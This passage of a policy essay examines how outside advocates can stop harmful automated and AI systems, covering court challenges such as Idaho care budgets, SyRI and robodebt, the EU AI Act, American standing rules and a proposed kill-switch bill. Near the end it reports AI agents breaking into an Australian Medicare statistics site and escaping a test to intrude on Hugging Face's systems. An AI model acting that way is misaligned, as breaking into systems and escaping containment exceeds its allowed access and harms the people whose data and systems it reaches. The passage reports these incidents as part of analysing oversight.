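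The difference between a stop that went unused and one that didn't exist is also unclear. Suppose a company could switch off its own system but no law obliges it to, so an advocate could only ask. Some readers will say that a stop was available, and others that nobody had the authority to demand one.

### How far to trust the count

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified each incident from the same reports. Perez didn't read all the incidents himself. The models agreed in 91% of cases on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what had stopped the system, and in 60% on what could have stopped it.

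The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two coders who each answer "no stop" four times out of five will agree about 65% of the time by chance. Perez settled the disagreements by his own judgement or by rules fixed in advance, and his default rule favoured the answer that weakened his argument. Reversing that default raises the share of incidents without a stop from 80% to about 86%. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed five. Among the 677 incidents that both models had classified identically without help, 82.6% had no stop. The finding that most reported harms were not stopped therefore looks fairly reliable.

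The split between legal and technical cases is less certain because it depends on how deepfakes are classified. Perez told the models to treat harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, and both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. When he counted 78 cases that the rule had settled as technical instead, the legal share fell from 80% to 68%. Moving all 249 would lower it to 41%, and technical cases would outnumber legal ones.

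No filter reliably catches deepfakes before anyone posts them, but a law can make platforms remove them. The United States' Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or an authorised representative. An advocate with that authorisation can request removal without going to court.

A more basic limitation is that the database contains only harms that somebody reported, half of them from 2024 or later. Journalists notice a fake video of a politician sooner than a pensioner's missing payment, and if a charity quietly talked an office out of using a bad model, the database probably has no record of it. So the 80% can't be read as the failure rate of advocates. Individual cases are more useful for judging how often advocates fail, although several involve systems much simpler than today's AI.

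### Care budgets in Idaho

The closest real case to Ruth's began in Idaho. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for adults with developmental disabilities there to live at home instead of in an institution. Every year an assessor fills in a form about each person's needs, and software turns the answers into a budget. For one woman, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach a final figure.

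On 1 July 2011 Idaho sent notices of lower budgets without explaining the cuts. The claimants alleged cuts of up to 42%, according to Courthouse News. Officials called the formula a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU sued in January 2012. A next friend brought the case for the first claimant, an adult called K.W. in the court papers. The court restored the claimants' old budgets and barred the state from cutting them again until it could send a proper explanation.

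That order protected only the people who had sued, and about 3,600 people were in the programme. In March 2014 the judge, Lynn Winmill, let the case go ahead on behalf of all of them and extended the order to cover them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2014) gives as reasons that only 10 to 15% of participants appealed against their budgets, and that each would probably have needed a guardian ad litem to sue separately. The state objected that some participants were content with less money. Winmill answered that everyone in the programme had an interest in proper notice and a fair hearing, whether or not they wanted to complain. The state also argued that the claimants had a motive to drag the case out, because they kept their old budgets until it ended. This is a fair worry about any surrogate who benefits from delay. The order restored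 about $16 million, as Boise State Public Radio's *Judge Halts Idaho Medicaid Cuts After ACLU Lawsuit* (2014) reported.

The lawsuit also revealed how the state had built its software. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), officials started with 3,512 records, threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and ended up with 733 that the statistical program could use. One of the rejected records gave a participant a budget of $24 million. A manager estimated that the tool would set the budget too low for about 15% of people, but nobody had checked which people. Staff used to review budgets by hand, and raised 62% of those they reviewed, until the state abolished that step. Participants could appeal, but the hearing officer had no power to change the budget.

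The ACLU says the court struck down the formula in March 2016. Winmill also ordered the state to pay the claimants' lawyers $400,234 for four years' work. Without such payments, few lawyers could afford to sue a department that, in his words, "has fought plaintiffs on every issue".

The state agreed in 2016 to build a fairer system but hadn't done so by November 2025, when the ACLU of Idaho updated its page, even though the court had appointed a special master in 2024 to speed things up. The department still wanted to keep the manual for its newer assessment secret, but the court refused twice, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). Meanwhile, Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says each participant's budget stays at the highest level it has reached since July 2011.

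That is a very strong block for an advocate without a veto. The drawback is that the state can't reduce a budget that is too high, although the judge left it free to remove people who no longer qualify.

### The Dutch fraud system

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, known as SyRI, linked records on work, tax, housing, benefits and much else to pick out people for officials to investigate for fraud. The government didn't tell people when SyRI had flagged them. They could ask whether a report about them existed, but few would have known to.

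A group of organisations sued the Dutch state in March 2018. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court first had to decide which of them could sue. Dutch law lets a foundation or association go to court to protect the interests named in its articles. On that basis, the court admitted three civil rights groups and an organisation representing therapists and their clients, without requiring them to produce anyone SyRI had flagged.

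The court would not consider the claims of the two individual citizens, both writers, because they couldn't show a concrete link between their own lives and the data in SyRI. The possibility that the system might one day process their records was not enough. That link is very hard to prove when a system doesn't tell people it has targeted them, so without the organisations there might have been no case.

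It also turned away the National Client Participation Council, which the law had set up so that benefit claimants could be heard. The council's job included consulting the minister and the benefit agencies regularly, but it had neither legal personality nor the right to sue. It could discuss SyRI with the minister but could not contest the result in court.

In February 2020 the court ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life. The judges accepted that welfare fraud was serious enough to justify linking records. But the government hadn't disclosed which warning signs it looked for or how the model combined them, so citizens and the court couldn't check for errors or bias. Because that was enough to decide the case, the organisations didn't have to prove that SyRI discriminated.

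The Hague District Court struck down the SyRI law but refused to order the government to publish its risk models or destroy the data it had collected. The government did not appeal, but by the end of the year the lower house had passed a broader data-sharing bill that critics called "Super SyRI".

### Visas, passengers and debts

From 2015 the British Home Office used software to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. Applicants rated red got closer scrutiny and were more likely to be refused. The rating depended partly on nationality, and a high refusal rate for one nationality could make later applicants of that nationality look riskier. Most of these people were abroad and did not know they had been rated.

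The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, challenged the tool under equality law with help from Foxglove, a group that brings cases about technology. In August 2020, before a judge had heard the arguments, the Home Office said it would suspend the tool and stop using nationality while it designed a replacement. It did not accept that it had broken the law. Applicants whom the tool had already marked red got no automatic remedy, and there is no judgment for other charities to rely on in later cases.

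The challenge to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro came much earlier in the system's life. Public defenders, who are state-paid lawyers for people who can't afford their own, worked with consumer and human rights groups. They first went to court in 2020, only to get documents about the project. In March 2022 they sued on behalf of the metro's passengers, relying mainly on data protection and consumer law. Brazil allows public defenders and established associations to bring such cases for the public at large. Within weeks, while the metro was still installing the system, a judge ordered it not to use facial recognition.

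Perez counts that order among his 41, but his count doesn't show how long each stop lasted. According to Brazilian news reports, an appeal court lifted the order later the same year, and the metro switched the system on in November.

Australia's robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax office records. It divided the annual figure evenly across the year and treated any mismatch as a debt. Someone who had spent six months on benefits with no earnings and then worked for the other six could seem to have hidden three months' wages. The full scheme started in 2016, and from 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that this averaging couldn't prove that anyone owed a debt. The tribunal didn't publish his rulings. The government didn't appeal against them and kept sending out debt notices.

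Victoria Legal Aid then looked for a client whose case could reach the Federal Court. It sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton in February 2019, but the government cancelled her debt and argued that there was nothing left to decide. Victoria Legal Aid tried again with Deanna Amato, who had found out about her debt when the government took her tax refund to pay it. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone. Eight days later it agreed to a court order that Amato's debt was invalid. Perez lists this as a stop by a court but notes that the government had already stopped the practice. A judge later put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, against about 433,000 people.

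A government can cheaply protect a bad system by cancelling the debt of one person who challenges it, and it could have reopened Ruth's case for the same reason. It is harder to settle a case this way when an organisation sues in its own name. The Dutch government, for example, could not have ended the SyRI case by deleting one person's file.

### Challenges that left the software running

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS rated him a high risk. Its maker cited trade secrets and wouldn't disclose how it weighed his answers. Loomis argued that this denied him a fair process because he couldn't challenge a calculation he couldn't see. He also argued that the program judged him by how groups of people behave.

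In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers behind his COMPAS score and that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS as long as the score was not the deciding factor and the report carried written warnings, including one about possible racial bias. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Perez uses COMPAS as his typical example of a legal gap because it would have been easy to switch off, but no institution had the job of doing so.

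Loomis and the Idaho claimants complained of much the same secrecy, and both had lawyers. But Idaho had to justify taking money from people who were entitled to care, and the judge in that case could order documents and hear evidence about the software. Loomis was appealing against a single sentence, so his judges could consider only whether that sentence was fair. Even if he had won, the obvious remedy would have been to sentence him again without the score.

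In a newer American case, Derek Mobley says that employers using software from Workday turned him down for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminates against older applicants, among others. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed him to pursue the age claim together with other applicants aged 40 or over. The ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminates or order Workday to change it. But it meant that applicants who had been rejected without explanation could learn that there might be a reason. Under the law on age discrimination, each of them has to choose to join the case, and Ruth would have left a letter inviting her to join in the drawer too. The judge's order in Idaho covered everyone in the programme automatically.

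### What the successful challenges had in common

| System | Who sued, and for whom | Right they relied on | Time in use before the stop | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho care budgets | Next friends and other claimants, later for about 3,600 people | Fair notice and hearing | Almost three years for most people | Cuts to budgets |
| SyRI | Four organisations, for the people they represent | Private life | About five years | Use of the law behind it |
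| UK visa tool | A charity, for visa applicants | Equal treatment | About five years | The tool, until a redesign |
| São Paulo metro | Public defenders and campaign groups, for passengers | Data protection and consumer rights | None | Facial recognition, for some months |
| Robodebt | Amato, for herself | Freedom from debts with no legal basis | Over three years | Debts from averaging alone |
| COMPAS | Loomis, for himself | Fair sentencing | Years, and still in use afterwards | Nothing |

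The successful challengers all relied on rights that already limited what the defendant could do without AI, rather than on a law about AI. This is encouraging for advocates in countries without an AI statute. It also supports Cohen and Suzor's warning that a wider right to sue achieves little if no law restrains the decision itself.

Every successful challenge in the table was against a public body. Perez found a similar pattern in 41 court orders, 28 of which rested on public law, such as constitutional rights and limits on officials, and 13 on private law, such as contract. In one of those 13, an Italian court held in 2020 that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully discriminated in how it ranked its riders. Trade unions brought that case without naming any individual rider as the victim. So advocates can win against companies, but a government usually owes the public more duties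 than a company does, and judges are used to enforcing them.

The challengers also attacked a rule or a method, even when only one person was in court. If Amato had merely shown that the agency got her wages wrong, she would have won her own case and left everyone else's debt in place. Carney made the right argument in his rulings, but they had no power over the scheme. These cases give the charity in Ruth's town a reason to challenge the general practice of closing silent claimants' cases, using Ruth as the example.

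These five are famous because they succeeded, however, and nobody seems to have counted the similar challenges that failed.

Secrecy doesn't reliably predict who wins. Both SyRI's model and the formula used to score Loomis were secret, but SyRI was struck down and Loomis lost, because the burden of proof fell on different sides. The Dutch government had to show that its safeguards were good enough, which it couldn't do without describing the model. Loomis had to show that the score had made his sentence unfair, but he needed to see the formula to do that. A rule that makes the operator explain its system may therefore help Ruth's charity more than another lawyer would.

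### Preventing harm or ending it

São Paulo is the only one of these cases in which the order came before the system was in use. The order lasted about eight months. The challengers could act early because the metro had to buy the equipment publicly and Brazilian law didn't make them wait until the cameras had misidentified a passenger. But when nobody has been hurt yet, judges have to weigh a predicted harm against a security system that somebody has already paid for, and some will prefer to wait and see.

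The other stops came years too late for many people but still protected others. A Nigerian student who applied for a British visa in September 2020 did not get a red rating based on her nationality. A disabled man in Idaho whose budget the software would have cut in 2015 kept the money. An advocate who ends one person's harm by stopping a whole system therefore also protects other people, who will rarely know it.

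The ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016) also requires the state to have a plan to ensure that every participant has a commitment from a suitable representative before anyone confirms a cut produced by the budget tool. Ruth's charity would want almost exactly that, because a person who never opens the notice would still have someone to represent her before the cut took effect.

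The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare says it will train and pay care coordinators to serve as representatives, but coordinators may hesitate to fight the department that pays them. The old budgets remain frozen, so the representatives have probably had few real cuts to oppose. The promise came only after a lawsuit lasting more than four years, and a decade later the new budget system that would test it still isn't running.

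## What current law lets an advocate do about an AI system

The advocates who stopped SyRI and the Idaho budget cuts did so without any law about AI. Legislators have since passed such laws in Europe, Asia and several American states. Most of these laws require companies and public bodies to assess, record and report more. Few give an outsider any power over a system that is already running, so an advocate will often do better with an older law.

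### Complaining under the EU's AI Act

If Ruth lived in Dublin, the EU's AI Act of 2024 would probably class the software that closed her case as "high-risk", because it helps a public authority decide who keeps a benefit. Article 27 requires the authority to assess such a system before first using it. The authority must name the groups the system is likely to affect, describe how it could harm them and explain how staff will deal with that harm. It sends the results to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that enforces the Act, but it doesn't need permission to use the system.

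A proper assessment would cover what happens to people who don't open their post. But the Act only encourages authorities to involve representatives of affected groups, so the office could complete the form without contacting the charity.

Article 86 would let Ruth ask the office to explain the software's role in the decision, if she knew it had one. The charity would get more from Article 85, which lets any person or organisation complain to the regulator about a breach of the Act, even without an injured client. But as Perez points out, the regulator only has to take the complaint "into account". Unlike the British rules on super-complaints, the Act sets no deadline for an answer.

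If a regulator investigates and finds that a system breaks the rules, it must require the operator to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most, and it must act itself if the operator does not. Under the Act, a recall can include disabling a system already in use. However, the model can keep closing cases during the investigation, and Article 85 does not let the charity compel the regulator to investigate.

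The charity might get a faster result by writing to the office. Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system if the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights. A letter showing that the office closes dementia cases at four times the usual rate would arguably give the office such a reason. Perez objects that deployers judge for themselves whether they have reason to suspend a system. But if the office ignored the letter, it would find it harder to claim later that it hadn't known about the problem.

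### Evidence for Ireland's rights bodies

Article 77 of the EU AI Act lets public bodies that already protect fundamental rights request any document the Act requires someone to keep about a high-risk system, if they need it for their work. Ireland has chosen nine such bodies, including the Ombudsman for Children's Office (OCO) and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC).

OCO's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), a submission on Ireland's draft law, explains that a body must read the documents first and can ask the regulator to organise a test of the system only if they don't settle the matter. OCO welcomed being able to ask for documents before anyone had complained, but objected that the draft did not clearly require regulators to tell the nine bodies about serious incidents. It also wanted a complaints procedure that children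 could use, and money for staff who can understand a description of training data. The draft mentioned children only in the office's own title.

OCO also complained that the draft left out the Article 27 assessment, but an EU regulation binds Irish authorities whether or not an Irish law repeats it.

In late 2025 the European Commission proposed that rights bodies should get their information through the market surveillance authority, not directly from the company or public body that holds it. IHREC's *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025) warned that the authority could then delay, filter or refuse requests. IHREC was criticising the proposal, not the law that the EU adopted the following year. It also argued that documents a rights body can't understand should count as insufficient, which would let the body ask for a test.

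What a body can do with the file depends on its legal powers. The Ombudsman for Children's Office (OCO) investigates complaints about public bodies and makes recommendations. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) can go to court in its own name over the human rights of a whole class of people, so it could use the file to try to stop the system.

Many of these powers are of little use yet because the Act's duties for high-risk systems have been postponed. The provisions on documents, complaints, explanations and collective actions appear to have kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and recruitment, and on 2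 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The postponed duties include the impact assessment and the deployer's duty to suspend.

Until December 2027, the charity can complain, but the office has far fewer duties it could have breached. The right to see documents is also of little use until someone is required to write them. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they already had into compliance, so an office that buys its software early may have even longer.

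### Suing without a named victim in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018 and doesn't depend on these dates. Article 80 lets a person authorise a non-profit that works on data protection to complain or sue on their behalf. A dementia charity might not qualify, so it would probably need help from a digital rights group. Ruth may also be unable to give valid authorisation, in which case someone with legal authority over her affairs would have to give it.

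Article 80 also lets each country allow such bodies to act without anyone's authorisation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German consumer federation could sue Meta, the owner of Facebook, without authorisation and without finding an individual whose rights Meta had violated. Identifying the kind of people affected was enough. This suits Ruth much better, but it is available only where national law allows it.

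A GDPR complaint is also harder to ignore than one under the AI Act. If the data protection authority doesn't deal with the complaint, or report on progress within three months, the complainant can go to court. The authority can ban an organisation from processing the data. In January 2025 the Italian authority did this to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, days after Euroconsumers, a coalition of consumer groups, complained about it. The authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, so it might well have acted against DeepSeek without the complaint.

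Consumer bodies can also enforce the AI Act under the EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020, because Article 110 of the Act adds it to the laws the directive covers. A body approved by its government can ask a court to order a business to stop breaking the law. It doesn't have to sign up customers or prove that any of them lost money. It can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues.

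Suppose a shopping app's AI assistant pressures people with dementia into paying for things they don't need. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's age or disability in ways that cause significant harm, and the Omnibus did not postpone that ban. An approved body could therefore take the app's owner to court now, which gives it a power to block if the judge is willing to act quickly.

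The directive covers only businesses, so it wouldn't help against the benefits office. Cases also cost money, and Irish law largely prevents outside investors from funding lawsuits. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties nevertheless brought Ireland's first representative action in 2025, over Microsoft's online advertising system.

### Whose injury counts in American courts

American federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has personally suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury. The defendant must have caused the injury, and a court must be able to remedy it. A charity therefore can't sue just because it is certain that an AI system is unlawful.

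*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned software that TransUnion, a credit bureau, used to compare people's names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. The software compared only first and last names, so it wrongly flagged thousands of people. The Supreme Court let 1,853 people in the case claim damages for the false label because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because a label that nobody else had seen had not yet hurt them. The Court accepted that a serious and imminent risk of harm could justify an order to prevent it, but an advocate would have to show that such a risk existed.

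Ruth has lost her income, so she clearly has an injury. It is less clear who may sue for her. The leading case is *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990). An Arkansas court had sentenced Ronald Simmons to death for murdering 14 members of his family, and Simmons refused to appeal. Jonas Whitmore, another prisoner on death row, tried to appeal for him. Whitmore said he had a stake of his own because a court might someday compare his crime with others in the state's records, and he would look worse if Simmons's case was missing. The Supreme Court considered this too speculative.

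The Court also refused to accept Whitmore as Simmons's next friend. A next friend must explain why the person can't appear for himself, for example because he is mentally incompetent or nobody can reach him. The next friend must also be truly dedicated to the person's best interests, and the Court noted a suggestion that a next friend should have a significant relationship with the person. Whitmore failed because the Arkansas courts had found Simmons competent to give up his appeal. The rule against what the Court called "uninvited meddlers" protected Simmons's choice, even though it meant he would be executed.

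Ruth's daughter would pass this test easily. The charity could show that Ruth can't sue for herself, but it might have no relationship with her if she has never used its services. The relationship requirement is harder to meet when the person who needs help is far away. In 2002 a federal appeal court refused to let a group of clergy, lawyers and professors challenge the detention of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, because the group had no relationship with any of the prisoners. In 2018 the same court ruled that the animal rights group PETA could not act as next friend to a monkey that had taken photographs of itself. The judges said Congress could allow next friends for animals but had not done so.

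The charity might try to sue in its own name, arguing that the closures used up its time and money. *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) makes this difficult. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decision to relax its rules on the abortion pill mifepristone. The doctors did not prescribe the pill but feared having to treat patients who had taken it, which the Supreme Court found too speculative. The associations relied on their spending on studies and public education, but the Court unanimously held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by campaigning against something.

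The Court kept a narrow exception from a 1982 case, which let a housing charity sue a landlord for lying to its Black testers about whether flats were vacant. The lies had interfered directly with the charity's advice to tenants. Ruth's charity might qualify if the office had given its helpline false information about claimants, but the cost of studying the closures and complaining about them would not count. The Court also rejected the argument that every government decision must have someone who can challenge it in court, and said that some complaints belong in politics.

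An association can still sue for its members if one of them has been injured. The Sierra Club did this after losing its case over Mineral King, rewriting its complaint to say that its members used the valley. A charity for people with dementia could do the same if some of those people, or perhaps their families, were members. State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are more generous than federal courts.

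The "protection and advocacy" organisations that the US Congress funds in every state for people with disabilities look more promising for Ruth. They can investigate abuse and neglect, obtain a person's records, in some cases without that person's consent, and go to court. Federal appeal courts have disagreed about whether they can sue without identifying an injured person. But the organisations have money, access to evidence and a legal mandate to act for people who did not choose them. Few AI laws give anyone these things.

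### Keeping the payments going

The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that officials must offer people on welfare a hearing before stopping their payments. It later declined to extend this rule to disability benefits. Where the rule applies, a claimant who requests a hearing in time usually keeps receiving payments until the decision. This protection, called suspensive effect, requires no new AI law. But someone has to request the hearing before the deadline, so a claimant who leaves the notice in a drawer can lose the protection.

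Otherwise the advocate must ask a judge for a preliminary injunction. She has to show that she will probably win, that waiting would do irreparable harm, and that an order would be fair to the other side and good for the public. An elderly woman facing eviction has a strong case on irreparable harm.

But such an order may protect only Ruth. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges generally can't block a policy for people who aren't part of the case. An advocate who wants to stop the software for all 80 people will usually need a class action like the one in Idaho, so she has to persuade the judge that their cases are similar enough to hear together.

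### State AI laws and the Kill Switch bill

American AI laws mostly leave enforcement to officials. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's penalties, though a whistleblower can sue over retaliation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also leaves enforcement to the Attorney General and requires developers to report incidents to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Perez notes that neither law authorizes the office receiving a report to interrupt the model.

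From January 2027, Colorado will give a consumer who suffers an adverse outcome the right to ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". That phrase may let a company refuse if reviews cost too much. The right also covers only that one decision, so the company can keep using the software to make others. Illinois went further on employment. Since January 2026, its civil rights law has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and a rejected applicant can file a charge herself.

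None of these provisions lets an official switch off a running system. The federal government used export controls to get Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced the following month, would create a power designed for shutting down AI systems. The Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' summary, states that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

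The bill is meant for disasters, and its triggers are a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model above a certain size, and a company that defied an emergency shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Even if 100 benefits offices together wrongly withheld £38.4 million a year, the damage would take about two years to reach $100 million.

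Under the bill, a developer would have to stop its system before contesting the order, which reverses the usual sequence. Perez reports that a petition for reconsideration, due within 48 hours, would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to decide on the petition, and a federal appeal court could then review the decision. An advocate could send the Secretary evidence but could not require the Secretary to issue an order. The bill had one co-sponsor when Perez wrote, and Congress had not passed it. The voluntary White House Accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 contains no stop provision.

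### Britain without an AI law

British courts are less strict about who may sue a public body. A charity can ask for judicial review if it has a "sufficient interest" in the decision, which an established charity in the field usually has. It normally has at most three months to apply, and the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it. If Ruth needs to be a party, someone can act as her litigation friend, the English version of a next friend.

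Private companies are harder to challenge. In 2021 the UK government decided against letting non-profit bodies bring data protection cases without authorisation from the people affected. Later that year the Supreme Court blocked a claim that Richard Lloyd, a former director of Which?, had brought against Google for about four million iPhone users. He alleged that Google had secretly tracked their browsing, but he had not tried to show what it did with each person's data or what harm each suffered, which he could not have done at a sensible cost.

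In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed much stronger regulation, with an AI bill that requires prior approval for systems with a high risk of harming human rights and a single independent body to oversee them. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, says that regulators can't test AI systems before release or prevent the release of dangerous ones.

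According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, this body could forbid a launch, order a system's withdrawal from the market, and order a remedy in an individual case without the person facing prohibitive costs. People could also raise concerns about AI with it. Prior approval would help people who will never complain, because a system would have to pass a test before it reached them. For Ruth, the power to order affordable individual remedies might matter more, provided the charity could apply for her and the body had to answer by a deadline.

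Regulators are less keen on a single body. The Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that the challenges AI poses for privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Computer Weekly reported that regulators preferred better coordination, because an AI system in a hospital raises different problems from one in a bank. The committee's proposal could address this if the new body relied on existing regulators for expertise, but companies that wanted to capture the regulator would still have a single target.

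The government was due to reply by 14 November 2026. On 17 November, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, were still advising businesses to look out for its response.

### Australia after robodebt

Australia's royal commission on robodebt recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government and a body to monitor them. The government accepted both recommendations in 2023 but had not carried them out when Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill in 2026. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the bill would require federal agencies to disclose where they use automation and to have staff oversee high-risk decisions, with the power to override them. It would also give people a right to a quick review.

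Chaney's main example was a tool that sets the level of home-care support for older Australians. For most of a year, staff could not change its result even when they believed it was wrong. The government let staff correct results only after complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and a revolt in the Senate, and then only if the results were "clearly incorrect".

None of those people needed the power to block the tool, so the episode is some evidence that consultation backed by political pressure can work. But it took months, and older people had the advantage of votes and well-organised charities. Chaney's override would help an older person, without anyone going to court, if the assessor noticed the mistake. It would do less for Ruth, because nobody at the office looks at her closure. A bill from an independent member also rarely becomes law without the government's support.

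### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez searched 40 laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies for powers to stop AI systems. He found binding powers in seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the European and Vietnamese laws and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four act on a service or its use. In California, for example, a company must withdraw a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer alters the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

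The count of seven out of 40 is low partly because 13 of the 40 are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and another 12 are international instruments, technical standards and company policies. Almost half of the remaining 15 contain a binding stop. Perez also left out laws that regulate an activity whether or not it uses AI, such as employment discrimination law, and advocates have used laws of this kind to stop systems. His survey is therefore good evidence that AI laws give advocates little help, but not that the same is true of the law as a whole.

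The laws differ most in what triggers a stop. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Most other triggers depend on the company noticing a risk or on an official finding that it has broken a rule.

Perez complains that AI law has "written out" the bystander. Anyone can press the emergency stop button beside an escalator, whatever their qualifications. An AI regulator acts mainly on what the company reports. Aviation regulators also depend on manufacturers and airlines, but they have independent investigators who can check what those companies say. A failed California bill would have silenced a chatbot when its user was in crisis, but even that bill left the decision to restart it to the operator's staff or agents.

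He overstates this a little. California's frontier law requires the Office of Emergency Services to take reports of critical incidents from the public, and anyone can complain under the AI Act, but the law doesn't oblige anyone to act on what bystanders say. Perez thinks that is often reasonable, since a person who has lost a loan wants the bank to reconsider the decision, not to switch off the model. That is true of Ruth, but the charity also has to consider 79 other people.

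Giving everyone the right to stop a system isn't enough either, and using that right may need to be someone's job. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Anyone could have pressed the stop button, but riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee pressed it. He died ten days later.

The table shows what an outside advocate, as distinct from the person affected, can do under laws now in force. Some of the duties that the advocate would enforce under the European laws listed start only in December 2027.

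| Regime | Consultation | Evidence | Reasoned reply | Standing | Suspension | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Encouraged | Documents, for designated rights bodies only | None guaranteed | Can complain, without a client | Only if the deployer or regulator acts | No |
| GDPR | Sometimes | The person's own data, with her authorisation | Progress or outcome within three months | With authorisation, or without it in some countries | If a regulator or court orders it | No |
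| EU consumer actions | No | Through the court | Through the court's judgment | Approved bodies, with no named victim | If a court grants a temporary order | No |
| US federal courts | No | Through the court | Through the court's judgment | Next friends, and groups with an injured member | By request in some benefit cases, otherwise by court order | No |
| California's frontier AI law | Can report an incident | No | No | No, only the Attorney General can seek penalties | No | No |
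| Judicial review in England | Only where another rule requires it | Through the court | Through the court's judgment | Anyone with a sufficient interest | If a judge orders it | No |

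## Whether an advocate can act in time against AI agents and their developers

An advocate can't use any of her rights until somebody tells her what an AI system has done. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read parts of the site's internal program files and created a small test file on the server. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

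OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a public address for reporting security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first looked at the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

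OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent opened patients' records. If the agent had opened them, even a patients' charity with standing, money and a sympathetic judge couldn't have acted for 83 days. A strict duty to report would have shortened the 29 days between 12 August and the email, but it wouldn't have helped in the weeks before OpenAI's review, when the company apparently didn't know either.

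An advocate won't necessarily learn anything from laws that require developers to report incidents. Perez notes that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York, but both states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. An outsider would have to wait for an annual summary.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could act because it controlled the systems under attack. An advocate for the people whose data was on those systems would not have known which developer to contact or sue.

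### Six places to halt an agent

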